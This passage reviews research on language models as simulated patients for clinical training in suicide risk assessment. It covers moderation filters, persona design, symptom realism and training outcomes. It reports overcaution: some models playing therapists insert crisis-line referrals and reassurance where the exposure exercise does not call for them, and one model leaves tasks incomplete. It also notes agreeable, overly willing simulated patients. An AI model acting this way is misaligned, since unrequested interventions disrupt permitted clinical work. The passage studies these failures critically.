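Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested a version of the idea, sometimes assumed by developers and researchers, that filters make therapeutic conversation impossible. They ran 258 transcripts of counselling between people, 154 showing good counselling and 104 poor, five times each through three moderation systems and took the majority verdict. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of the material as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%.

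About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. Counsellors often give advice, so the category caught routine exchanges. Without it, Llama Guard would have flagged roughly 3%, close to the other two. A simulated patient seldom gives professional advice, so this category should rarely flag the patient's own answers.

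Kim and colleagues then compared the flags with human labels. Recall, the share of labelled harms that a system catches, was only 0.09 for OpenAI's service, 0.03 for ShieldGemma and 0.34 for Llama Guard. Balanced accuracy, which averages a system's success rates on harmful and harmless cases, was between 0.51 and 0.53 for all three, while guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard's figures imply that it flagged about a third of both the harmful and the harmless cases.

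The paper describes those labels in two ways, so it is unclear what they measured. In the description of the method, two annotators marked transcripts for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, following OpenAI's categories. In the results, the labels identify toxic or inappropriate responses by the therapist, which would include belittling a client. A client's calm talk about self-harm could fit the first description but not the second.

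If the labels marked sensitive subjects, low recall is good news for a training program that uses simulated patients, because the filters left most talk about those subjects alone. If they marked toxic therapists, the result concerns the counsellor's behaviour and is almost no evidence about the patient's. In that case, it is a warning to anyone relying on these systems to catch bad advice from a chatbot.

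The flag rates do not depend on the labels, and they are evidence against the broad claim, because at least two of the three systems would let nearly all of this counselling through. But this was general counselling, and the one flagged conversation the paper prints is about a client who got angry and pushed a sister aside. A system that flags 2% of such conversations could flag a much higher share of those about suicide. The systems also judged whole transcripts, where one sentence about wanting to die may count for less than in a filter that checks each message separately.

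Filters may interfere more with clinical text about suicide. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a product that transcribes and writes up sessions for licensed psychologists and psychiatrists. The filter kept blocking routine phrases, including statements that a patient had denied suicidal thoughts or had no intention of self-injury. Müller had adjusted the filter settings and asked for an exemption from the self-harm category. Microsoft had forwarded the request, but nothing had changed.

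A Microsoft moderator acknowledged that the filter can mistake such notes for real intent, and said Microsoft would consider exceptions for tightly controlled clinical services if the developer documented safeguards such as verified clinician logins, patient consent and records of who had used the data. The complaint comes from one developer and includes no counts or logs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It is consistent with the experience with Llama-3.3, whose simulated patients also lost denials that mentioned self-harm.

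### Crisis lines in the middle of therapy

The closest large study of safety training had models play the therapist rather than the patient. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes bearable. A therapist who calms the patient down at the wrong moment interrupts the treatment.

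The researchers took 250 patient turns from a set of synthetic therapy conversations and asked each model to respond as the therapist. Three other language models judged the responses against a rubric and a reference answer. In 274 flagged cases, the therapist mentioned crisis lines or emergency services when the exercise did not call for them. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite advised a patient remembering a car accident to contact emergency services or a crisis line if the sensations became unmanageable.

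Suhas and colleagues also counted how often the responses contained the phrase "you are safe", which is comforting in most conversations but works against this treatment. In a second experiment, they gave the models 29 exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought. They added a sentence expressing distress to each exercise, such as a mention of thoughts of self-harm.

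| Model playing the therapist | Flagged cases of crisis resources in exposure therapy | Exposure responses containing "you are safe" | Distress-added exercises with a safety insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 41.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 36.8% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 34.4% | 31.0% |

The 274 cases cannot be converted into a rate per response, because more than one judge may have flagged the same response. The models still differed greatly. Sonnet hardly ever mentioned a crisis line in exposure therapy, but it told patients they were safe about as often as Qwen did.

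In the second experiment, Gemini and Qwen inserted no crisis resources, though they had inserted the most in the first. Sonnet often finished the exercise and then asked about the client's safety. The instructions for this experiment were to leave out crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger, which may explain the change in Gemini and Qwen, although the tasks also differed in other ways. It is debatable whether Sonnet was wrong to ask, since many clinicians would want a therapist to follow up when a client mentions thoughts of self-harm.

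GPT-OSS-20B's failures were less obvious. It left out part of the therapeutic task in 8% of the ordinary exercises and 29% of those with added distress, sometimes stopping mid-sentence. Suhas and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but it is also the smallest open-weight model in the test, so limited ability could be part of the cause.

The study's title claims more than its design can establish. Suhas and colleagues did not compare any model with a version that lacked safety training, so they cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of other training. No clinician checked the judges' verdicts, and the judges disagreed widely. One gave the therapists an average appropriateness rating of 0.52, and another gave them 0.90. Only six of the 250 patient turns involved an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm.

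The study shows that some models react to distress with reassurance and crisis lines even in a clinical setting where this is out of place, and that the tendency varies between models. Its rates do not apply to simulated patients, however. A therapist is a kind of helper, so a model playing one can add a crisis line without leaving the role, whereas a model playing Martin would have to break character. In a training interview, most of the distress is also in the model's own lines, and the trainee speaks calmly, which gives the model less to react to. That could make a crisis-line message less likely, but it could equally lead the model to soften the patient's answers instead.

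### Do models break character as patients?

Most research on how models handle suicidal talk puts the model in the role of listener. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), for instance, distinguishes refusing to help with something harmful from refusing to engage with a person seeking help. Far fewer studies have tested models that play the person in distress.

The interviews in *The Average Patient* are the best direct test so far. The researchers told the models that the interview was part of a clinician-training simulation and that they should stay in character. Once the persona was at least moderately depressed, the simulated patient expressed thoughts of being better off dead in 95 to 100% of interviews. The researchers could measure this in six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so these companies' safety training did not prevent a simulated patient from giving this answer.

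The models also followed more specific personas. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro the symptoms of a real survey respondent, in every interview they admitted to suicidal thoughts if the persona had them and denied them if it did not.

This covers only the beginning of a suicide risk assessment. The script included one question about suicide, which the patient answered in one to three sentences. It didn't include Martin's harder questions about method, intent and plans, where safety training is more likely to interfere. The six models are also older than the ones that companies were promoting at the end of 2026, and newer training may have changed the result in either direction.

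In *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient in a suicide risk assessment exercise also stayed in role when asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and added no safety disclaimer. Its persona was much more detailed than a one-line description and set out what the patient would say openly, what the patient would reveal only after some trust had developed, and what should keep the model from breaking character. This is a single case study, so it shows that such a patient is possible but not how often one would fail.

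Researchers can measure softening only if they know what the patient should have said. In the questionnaire experiments of *The Average Patient*, models given one-line personas that named a severity reported suicidal thoughts in 84 to 100% of questionnaires with moderately high to high depression scores. When the same models played clients described in counselling intake forms, the figure fell to between 0 and 20%, compared with 42% among real people with similar scores. Safety training could have contributed, but a model may also report no suicidal thoughts because the intake form doesn't mention any. An author who wants Martin to be suicidal should therefore write that into the persona rather than expect the model to infer it from his depression.

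Simulated patients can also be too mild for reasons other than safety training. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) argues that existing simulated clients cooperate too readily with the therapist because simulators generate replies without modelling why a client might resist. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) does blame safety training for weak role-play, but it studied villains. It found that models became less convincing as characters became less moral, especially when the part called for deceit or cruelty. The finding applies only loosely to suicidal patients, who are not villains. It may apply more closely to a patient who lies to a doctor about drug use, because the model must deceive the person it is talking to.

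The clearest report of simulated patients breaking character comes from *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots. It used models to play distressed users, some with delusions, in 16-turn conversations that ended in talk of suicide, self-harm or harming others. Closed-source models playing these users often left the role after the chatbot under test gave a harmful reply, though the paper gives no rate. A clumsy trainee could conceivably set off the same reaction by dismissing Martin's suicidal thoughts or agreeing that his family would be better off without him, just when the trainee most needs to see how a patient would respond.

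Aquilina and colleagues solved the problem by using a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, to play the users. Two raters trained in clinical psychology judged how much distress a sample of its messages expressed. Their ratings closely matched the levels the researchers had specified, including the final stage of self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

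## Is the patient realistic once it is free to speak?

A simulated patient can answer every question and still be unlike real patients. Suppose ten students each interview a different simulated patient with severe depression, and no filter interferes. Each interview seems convincing, but when the students compare notes, they find that all ten patients sleep badly, eat badly, feel worthless and want to die. Real patients with equally severe depression differ much more, and many of them are not suicidal.

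Trainees can easily confuse this fault with the effects of safeguards. If Martin says that he has never thought about suicide, safety training may have softened his answer, or his persona may not have mentioned suicide, leaving the model to answer as a typical depressed man. Operators can find a filter's interventions in their logs, but unrealistic answers aren't marked there, so finding the fault requires comparing many simulated patients with data from real people.

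### Equal scores, different symptoms

*The Average Patient* compared its 17 models' questionnaire answers with nine sets of answers from people. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders and other conditions. The main set for depression came from 41,714 American adults who completed the PHQ-9 in a national health survey. Another came from 2,359 older people in rural China who were joining a depression trial.

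The researchers compared only responses with the same total score, so that a difference could not simply be due to the simulated patients being sicker. Two people can both score 18 out of 27 on the PHQ-9 with very different answers. One might score 3 on six questions and 0 on the other three, while the other scores 2 on all nine. The gaps between their scores on each question add up to 12 points.

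Among people with totals from 15 to 24, two responses with the same total differed by about 7 points on average, while two responses from the same model differed by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Across the nine comparisons, wherever there was enough data to tell, people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models.

The simulated patients also reported nearly every symptom. At the same PHQ-9 totals, 99 to 100% of the models' responses included all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 47 to 60% of people's. This pattern did not hold on every questionnaire; on one about physical complaints, for example, the models reported fainting much less often than people with the same totals, perhaps because fainting seems atypical.

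Only 2.5% of participants in the Chinese trial reported all nine symptoms, compared with 5% of American survey respondents with the same scores. The survey respondents may therefore be a better standard than they seem, even though they are not necessarily patients.

People can fake symptoms without this uniformity. The comparison reused data from a study in which 39 healthy students faked an injury to claim a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, these students answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. The study was small, with 69 injured students, but the students who faked an injury chose their symptoms more realistically than any of the models.

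### Why models play an average patient

The researchers' explanation, which they call the average-patient hypothesis, is that a model with only a short persona gives each symptom the level typical of the condition and severity. A simulated patient with moderate depression would then score about 2 on every PHQ-9 question, for a total of about 18. A real person with moderate depression scores between 10 and 14, usually because they have some symptoms and not others.

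| Severity in the persona | Typical score on each question | Total this predicts | PHQ-9 range for that severity | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 9 | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 2 | 18 | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | Between 2 and 3 | – | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 3 | 27 | 20–27 | 25 |

The prediction is approximate, but it explains why the scores were usually too high. Depending on the model, 61 to 100% of responses to the three milder personas scored above the stated range.

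The models may have read "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10. To test this, the researchers gave two models a persona that described only mild effects on daily life and did not state a severity. Between 94% and 98% of the responses still scored above the mild range.

A short persona that names only one of four severities cannot produce much variety, because it distinguishes only four kinds of patient. Any other difference between patients has to come from randomness in the model's answers, and the models tended to choose the same answer each time. A longer persona should therefore add variety only if the extra text affects the symptoms.

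### Which personas produce more varied patients

The researchers tried several changes with seven models. The table shows the median variation as a share of the variation among people with the same PHQ-9 total.

| What the model received | Variation compared with people |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same line with a name, age, job and source of stress | 23% |
| The same line with a reminder that people differ | 29% |
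| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| Intake forms from a published counselling simulator | 39% |
| Long personas written with clinical psychologists | 41% |
| Five real people's completed questionnaires as examples | 48% |

Adding a biography to the persona had only a small effect, and the researchers concluded from this that little of the added information reached the answers. Larger models were not reliably more varied, and letting models reason before answering did not solve the problem. None of the 52 combinations of model and prompt reached more than 57% of human variation.

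Giving the models a real person's symptoms worked better than naming only a severity in the persona. The researchers gave five models a survey respondent's PHQ-9 answers as private background, and the models described those symptoms in an interview. Another model then rated the interviews on the eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. Two patients with the same total differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points across these symptoms, compared with 0.4 to 1 point when the persona gave only a severity. The interviews preserved half to two thirds of the variation in the original answers. A school without access to suitable records could use invented profiles from a statistical model of the survey, which gave similar results.

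Some of the variation was lost because the simulated patients exaggerated mild symptoms. Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts. When a profile listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", the students rated it as more frequent three quarters of the time. The comparison left out suicidal thoughts, but if the simulated patients exaggerate those too, one who occasionally wishes to be dead may sound like one who wishes it most days.

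### Severe depression without suicidal thoughts

Suicide risk assessment requires a set of simulated patients in which depression and suicidal thoughts do not always occur together. Among survey respondents with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, 43% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. When the 17 models were given one-line personas, the figure ranged from 60 to 100%.

The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on the simulated patients' questionnaires to predict whether a patient would report such thoughts from the other eight answers. They then tested the model on real survey respondents.

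| Total on the other eight questions | People who reported such thoughts | Prediction learned from simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 5–9 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 10–14 | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| 15–19 | 38.5% | 73.3% |
| 20–24 | 57.5% | 99.1% |

Simulated patients therefore wrongly teach that everyone with severe depression is suicidal and that people with mild symptoms are safe. Over 40% of people in the top group reported no suicidal thoughts. Mild symptoms are so common that, by these figures, more than a third of the people who reported suicidal thoughts scored below 10 on the other questions. A trainee who had practised only with simulated patients might not think to ask people with mild symptoms about suicide.

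If every severely depressed patient is suicidal, a trainee can also get the answer right without asking. The same weakness appeared when an automatic interviewer and rater assessed the other eight symptoms. When patients had real symptom profiles, the interviewer and rater correctly judged whether a symptom was present 96 to 98% of the time, while assuming that every symptom was present would have been right 81% of the time. When patients had one-line personas, that assumption was as accurate as the interview, because symptoms were almost never absent.

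Small changes to the persona can greatly change how often simulated patients report suicidal thoughts. When a one-line persona specified moderately severe or severe depression, every patient from all seven models reported them. When the researchers replaced the severity with an equivalent target score, the rate fell to 6% for Llama-3.3 but only to 88% for GPT-4.1. The long personas written with psychologists gave rates of 32 to 72% among patients with high scores, closer to the human figure. With intake forms, patients reported almost no suicidal thoughts, as the previous section described.

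A teacher should therefore tell the model whether the patient has suicidal thoughts, even if the answer is no. Models follow this information reliably, as the interviews based on real profiles showed. A teacher could write a second patient who is as depressed as Martin but has no wish to die, and give each patient to half the class.

### Patients who hold something back

Trainees also need patients who hide their suicidal thoughts. The builder has to specify when the patient should talk about these thoughts, because a model that is only given them in its persona may reveal them the first time anyone asks. Dror and colleagues did this within the persona, by separating what their patient would say openly from what it would say only with some trust.

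Experts can also write general principles for the patient's behaviour. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes Roleplay-doh, a system by Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) that draws such principles from experts' feedback and adds them to the model's instructions. A crisis-line supervisor who found Martin too forthcoming might add the principle that he makes a joke the first time someone asks about suicide. The supervisor could do this without programming and reuse the principle for other patients.

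In *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), patients can instead hide how parts of their problem are connected. A model called the Observer reads a patient's profile and draws a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which of these trigger or worsen others. Clinicians specified which kinds of connection patients with each disorder tend to overlook or withhold, and the system marks 1 to 16% of the connections as hidden at the start.

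A second model, the Actor, plays the patient. It receives the whole network, including the hidden arrows, which it may reveal when the conversation touches on them. During training, the Observer redraws the network from finished conversations, and the Actor learns to favour conversations whose redrawn network closely matches the original. The Actor therefore learns to convey the patient's psychology without having to copy a particular wording.

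For substance misuse, the system can hide links from emotions, thoughts or events to behaviour. A patient might admit to drinking and to arguments at home but not see that one leads to the other. This is realistic and useful for practising therapy. But hiding a link doesn't hide the facts it connects, so a builder who wants Martin to deny his suicidal thoughts still has to say so in Martin's instructions.

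### A patient who misuses alcohol

Some simulators keep a record of the patient's state of mind and update it during the conversation. Steenstra and colleagues built one called SimPatient to teach motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps patients find their own reasons to change. Its patients misuse alcohol and appear on screen as animated figures in a clinician's office.

SimPatient scores four things from 1 to 10: the patient's control over drinking, confidence in resisting it (self-efficacy), awareness of the problem, and the strength of alcohol's pull (reward). The scores start at random values, so one patient may arrive confident and another hopeless. A sample session began like this:

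| Turn | What the patient said, in brief | Control | Self-efficacy | Awareness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was glad to have space to talk | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | Had been struggling, and found some days harder than others | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | Was drinking more than intended on quiet evenings | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | Drank to escape silence and loneliness | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

On the third turn, the counsellor typed a sympathetic remark and asked to hear more about the drinking. Three separately instructed copies of GPT-4o then handled the turn:

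1. The first wrote the patient's reply, using the persona, the conversation so far and the counsellor's latest message. It also chose gestures for the animated figure.
2. The second classified the counsellor's message under a standard coding manual, as a reflection of the patient's feelings and a question.
3. The third read the message and the reply and updated the scores. It lowered control from 5 to 4 because the patient admitted to drinking more than intended, and raised awareness from 8 to 9 because the patient knew that it was not helping.

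The new scores could then influence the patient's later replies. After the session, the counsellor could see each score and the reason for it, which no real patient can provide.

The reasons also show mistakes. On the fourth turn, the model lowered control from 4 to 3, again giving the reason that the patient was drinking more than intended. The patient had not repeated this, so the model counted one admission twice. Control and self-efficacy each fell by a point every turn as the patient opened up to a sympathetic counsellor, so the scores may have measured how much the patient had revealed as well as how the patient was coping.

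None of the four scores measures trust in the counsellor. A developer adapting this design for suicide risk assessment could add a trust score and have Martin deny his suicidal thoughts until it reached a certain level. The trainee could see afterwards which remarks had brought Martin closer to telling the truth.

Ten professional counsellors and eight students tried SimPatient in three ten-minute sessions each. They rated the realism of the changing scores 7.9 out of 10 on average. When they guessed who the patient was meant to be, 94% got the gender right and 72% the occupation, but their guesses about age, ethnicity and personality were not significantly better than chance. Steenstra and colleagues say they did not formally test whether the scores were accurate.

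Several participants found the patient too willing to change. One said that real patients relapse more often, and another noticed that the patient was bad at lying about what had happened between sessions. Steenstra and colleagues link this to training on human feedback, which tends to make models agreeable. Such training differs from safety training, so removing a self-harm filter or choosing a model that refuses less would not necessarily make the patient less agreeable.

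### What drug-use scenarios need

A simulated patient who uses drugs has to be able to describe cravings, defend the habit, understate how much they take and sometimes lie about a relapse. The model rarely needs to explain how to obtain or prepare a drug, because a counsellor has little reason to ask. Counsellors should therefore be able to practise most of these conversations without the details that safeguards are meant to block.

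Steenstra and colleagues mention no blocked messages or refusals. That is encouraging, but their simulated patients discussed alcohol, which is legal, and talked mainly about feelings and habits. The result is much weaker evidence that a simulated patient who injects heroin could speak freely, especially if a nurse has to ask about doses or shared needles. An operator would need to test those questions separately.

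### Clinicians' ratings and patient data

Developers usually ask clinicians whether a simulated patient seems real. In Li and colleagues' study, 30 mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile for a condition they said they knew how to treat. They then interviewed that patient for 15 minutes in each of four simulators, without knowing which simulator they were using. SimAI got the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.6 out of 5. One evaluator praised a severely depressed patient who gave exhausted answers such as "Numb" and "Not sure".

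SimAI was less good at keeping the patient consistent with the role, scoring 3.9 compared with 4.5 for the best of the other simulators. It also scored slightly lower than the best of the others for how much it challenged the counsellor.

Clinicians can notice things that a questionnaire cannot measure, such as a patient's tone or an unconvincing lie. But each evaluator met only one patient per simulator, so none could tell whether the simulator's next patient would have the same symptoms. The results of PSI-Bench (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), a test for simulators of depressed patients, agree closely with experts' judgments. *The Average Patient* points out that, like the clinicians' evaluations, it measures whether a transcript looks plausible rather than how the answers compare with real people's.

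Studies that use patient or population data tend to find faults that ratings miss. *The Average Patient* summarises two of them. *Plausible patients, impossible populations* (Keough, 2026) simulated 120 demographic groups, most of which came out more depressed than the same groups in a national survey. It used the PHQ-8, which has no question about suicide. *Simulating eating disorder patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that scores bunched at the maximum and that patients meant to be sicker did not reliably score higher. *The Average Patient* also compared models with Mexican adults on the same questionnaire. The models reported every symptom in 71 to 100% of responses, compared with 18% for people with the same total scores.

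Li and colleagues measured variety by simulating each of 45 patients four times. SimAI's patients varied more than those of Roleplay-doh and two other simulators, particularly on past treatment and risk. Roleplay-doh's patients stayed closest to their profiles. The study compared SimAI only with other simulators, not with people. Most of the variety in behaviour was present before the special training, since the underlying model scored 0.94 out of 1 with only a profile, and the full system scored 0.97.

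Making the models' answers more varied can make them less realistic. In one experiment, *The Average Patient* changed the answers at random until they varied as much as people's, and the combinations of symptoms became less realistic than before. Among real people with the same total score, for instance, poor sleep tends to accompany tiredness, and random changes weaken such links.

A school choosing a simulator therefore needs clinicians to judge individual conversations, and data from real patients to check whether the simulated patients are realistic as a group. For suicide, the data so far cover little more than the one PHQ-9 question on the subject. None of these studies compared what simulated patients say about methods, plans and intent with records of real suicide risk assessments. On those topics, teachers still have to rely mainly on clinicians who have asked patients about them.

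## Does practice with a simulated suicidal patient make clinicians better?

A simulated patient may teach well without being perfectly realistic, just as classmates were good substitutes for actors in Bosse and colleagues' course. The training works if someone who has interviewed Martin then does better with a real patient who is thinking about suicide.

None of the seven relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 directly tested whether practice with a simulated suicidal patient makes clinicians better at assessing suicide risk. Clinicians usually feel slightly more confident after one session. The strongest evidence about skill comes from general counselling, where trainees did better with feedback than with practice alone.

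### Confidence after a single session

In four of the studies, people rated their confidence, spent about 20 minutes with a simulated suicidal patient, read automatic feedback and then rated it again. None of the four had a comparison group.

Elyoseph and colleagues had their 43 professionals interview either Sarah or a male patient during an online seminar. Two thirds of the professionals already had more than ten hours of training in suicide prevention. Elyoseph and Levi-Belz (2026, *BMC Psychiatry*) tested a very similar simulator, also with Sarah as the patient, at a summer school on suicidal behaviour. The 27 psychiatrists came from 20 countries and could interview her in their preferred language.

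*A step toward the future?* (Levkovich, Haber and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulator for gatekeepers, people such as teachers and social workers who may meet someone at risk and who learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to a service. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues), 20 nurses and nursing assistants in Montpellier each drew up a safety plan with "Sophie", a simulated patient who had recently broken off a suicide attempt. A safety plan lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the home safer.

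The table shows average self-ratings before and after the session, on scales with a maximum of 10.

| Study | Model | Participants | Confidence | Willingness to help suicidal people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elyoseph and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43 mental health professionals | 6.0 to 6.4 | 4.76 to 5.00, not significant |
| Elyoseph and Levi-Belz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 psychiatrists | 6.7 to 7.6 | 6.5 to 7.59 |
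| Levkovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | 89 adults | 4.96 to 5.88 | 6.79 to 6.89, not significant |
| Nobile and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 nurses and nursing assistants | 7.8 to 8.1, not significant | 6.65 to 7.75 |

Every average rose, but none by much more than one point. The practice may have caused the increases, but so may spending 20 minutes thinking about suicide, or wanting to respond favorably to a tool the researchers had just demonstrated. Elyoseph and Levi-Belz acknowledge that a comparison group that spent the same time listening to a lecture would help separate these explanations.

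The participants may also have been unusually receptive. Levkovich and colleagues recruited theirs from an online community interested in AI and mental health care. Elyoseph, Levkovich, Haber and Levi-Belz helped build all four simulators and worked on all four studies, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

Willingness to help increased clearly only in the two studies that used Claude. This difference can't be attributed to the model, because the settings also differed. The Claude sessions took place in a classroom or a hospital, while participants in the GPT-4o studies joined online seminars from home. One of those participants mentioned having the seminar running in the background during the interview.

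### Why a one-tailed result near the threshold is weak

Elyoseph and colleagues reported that the rise in confidence from 6.0 to 6.4 was statistically significant (P = .027). A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the session had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below .05.

However, this was a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the direction of improvement. A two-tailed test also counts equally large declines, which doubles the P value to about .054, just above the threshold.

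A one-tailed test is reasonable if confidence cannot fall, or if a fall would not matter. Elyoseph and colleagues justified theirs by citing earlier research in which training either raised confidence or left it unchanged. But a session that ends with a score of 6 out of 10 could easily lower a clinician's confidence, as one of their participants warned, and a fall would matter to anyone deciding whether to use the simulator.

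The p-values .027 and .054 are close, but they fall on either side of the usual .05 threshold, so the conclusion depends on the choice of test. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly no change to a gain of 0.8 points, so the true effect could be negligible.

The P value for willingness to treat suicidal patients (.257) matches a two-tailed test, although the paper describes its tests as one-tailed. A one-tailed test would give about .13, which is also not significant.

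Nobile and colleagues' finding about willingness is also weak, because it rests on a single P value of .03. They compared five ratings before and after the session, and only willingness to manage a patient with active suicidal thoughts changed significantly. If the session had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 23% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower because the five ratings were related to each other. The nurses also started with high ratings, which left little room for improvement.

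The other two studies found clearer increases in confidence. Levkovich and colleagues' result would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but they overstated its size. They reported an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.67, which would be very large. The other figures in the paper imply about 0.55, a moderate effect. Those figures also imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.67, so the researchers probably copied the wrong number from their software.

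It is also unclear who took part in the gatekeeper study. The abstract describes all participants as mental health professionals. But according to the methods section, professional practitioners were excluded, and "mental health professionals" means people with only introductory training or assistant roles. The results section lists physicians and social workers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the simulator helped beginners or people with years of training.

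In Elyoseph and Levi-Belz's study, the psychiatrists with the least experience gained the most confidence. This could mean that the simulator suits beginners, or just that beginners had more room to improve. In the earlier study of 43 professionals, those with more experience started out more confident.

### Students who do not ask about suicide

In *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what trainees do in an interview, which confidence ratings cannot show. At the University of Tübingen, 148 medical students each interviewed one of three depressed patients played by GPT-4. The patients differed in how severe their depression was and how far their suicidal thoughts had gone, on a scale from a passive wish to be dead to suicidal acts. The students had 20 minutes, and their teachers had explicitly told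 them to ask about suicide.

The researchers analysed 135 of the interviews. About 69% of these students found the patient convincing or better, and 79% said they would use the program at least sometimes. But only 60% correctly identified the severity of the depression, and only 67% correctly identified the stage of suicidal thinking, which the other 44 students misjudged.

Some of the errors about depression came from the case description. Three more experts read the description of the patient meant to be moderately depressed and found unintended symptoms that made the depression severe. If they are right, 67% of students assessed severity correctly, rather than 60%. GPT-4 also sometimes made the patients sound sicker than intended, as happened with the simulated patients in the previous section.

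Two experts read 23 interviews to find out what had gone wrong. Five of these students never raised the subject of suicide, nine asked too little to judge the risk, and nine explored it adequately. Holderried and colleagues conclude that most students neglected the subject, but they chose these 23 interviews from those in which students had misjudged the patient. Students who judged correctly may well have asked more, so 14 out of 23 is a poor estimate for the whole class. If all the other students had asked enough, only about 10% of the class would have asked too little or nothing.

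However, the experts found that some students had marked symptoms correctly without getting enough information from the conversation, so they must have guessed. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can assess suicide risk therefore has to read the interview as well as the student's conclusion.

The patients were sometimes very evasive when students did ask about suicide, though they never denied suicidal thoughts. Some of the evasion was intentional, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to act reluctant. GPT-4's safety training could have added to it, but this study cannot separate the two causes. Holderried and colleagues recommend giving beginners clearer hints that the patient is at risk.

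This study did not measure improvement, because each student did one interview and had no earlier test for comparison. It does show how a simulator can help a teacher find a gap in students' skills. Many of these students knew that asking about suicide is standard practice but still found it hard to do, which a written exam could easily have missed.

### Practice with and without feedback

The best test of whether simulated patients improve skill excluded suicidal ideation because the participants might find it distressing. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 94 people with some background in a subject such as psychology or nursing and less than a year of counselling experience. The participants used CARE, a training program in which GPT-4o plays patients that experienced counsellors designed with the Roleplay-doh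 method.

Each participant had three typed conversations:

1. A ten-minute test with a man who felt abandoned after the holidays.
2. A 20-minute practice session with a veteran who wanted to see his children again.
3. A second ten-minute test, with a young adult who had low self-esteem and family problems.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group only practised, while the other could also read automatic feedback on their messages during practice, including explanations and suggestions for better wording. Software then measured how often each person used certain skills in the two tests.

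The table shows the changes in percentage points. A dagger marks those the researchers found statistically significant. A decrease is an improvement only in the last row.

| Share of the trainee's messages with | Practice only | Practice and feedback | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6† | +5.4 | 15† |
| Strong reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7† | 2.3 |
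| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6† | 4.1 |
| Suggestions that needed improvement | −5.9† | −5.5 | 0.4 |

The 15-point gap in empathy is the most convincing result. Both groups met the same patients, so the gap is good evidence that the feedback helped. The feedback group also improved at reflections and questions, but not significantly more than the other group.

It is less certain that practice on its own reduced empathy. Everyone met the patients in the same order, and the last patient was less open about her feelings than the others. That may have led participants to ask for information instead of responding to emotions. The study had no group that took both tests without practising in between, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the change of patient.

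Louie and colleagues also suggest that trainees learned from how the patients reacted. The patients were sceptical of advice, so trainees in both groups gave bad advice less often. But the patients responded much the same way whether or not the trainee showed empathy, so trainees without feedback had little reason to keep showing it.

A simulated suicidal patient could reward empathy more clearly. In Elyoseph and Levi-Belz's simulator, the patient, Sarah, was designed to disclose her suicidal thoughts only after at least seven supportive exchanges, and judgemental replies could make her withdraw or become aggressive. Trainees might learn that empathy leads to disclosure. Louie and colleagues expect that trainees would still need feedback, because a patient's reaction can discourage a poor approach without showing them a better one.

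The scoring may have favoured trainees who received feedback, because the researchers trained both the feedback model and the scoring software on the same expert-annotated counselling transcripts. Those trainees may have learned to give the kinds of reply that the software scored highly. The scoring was also only moderately accurate, particularly for reflections. Clinicians could have checked the result by rating all the final interviews without knowing which group each trainee was in.

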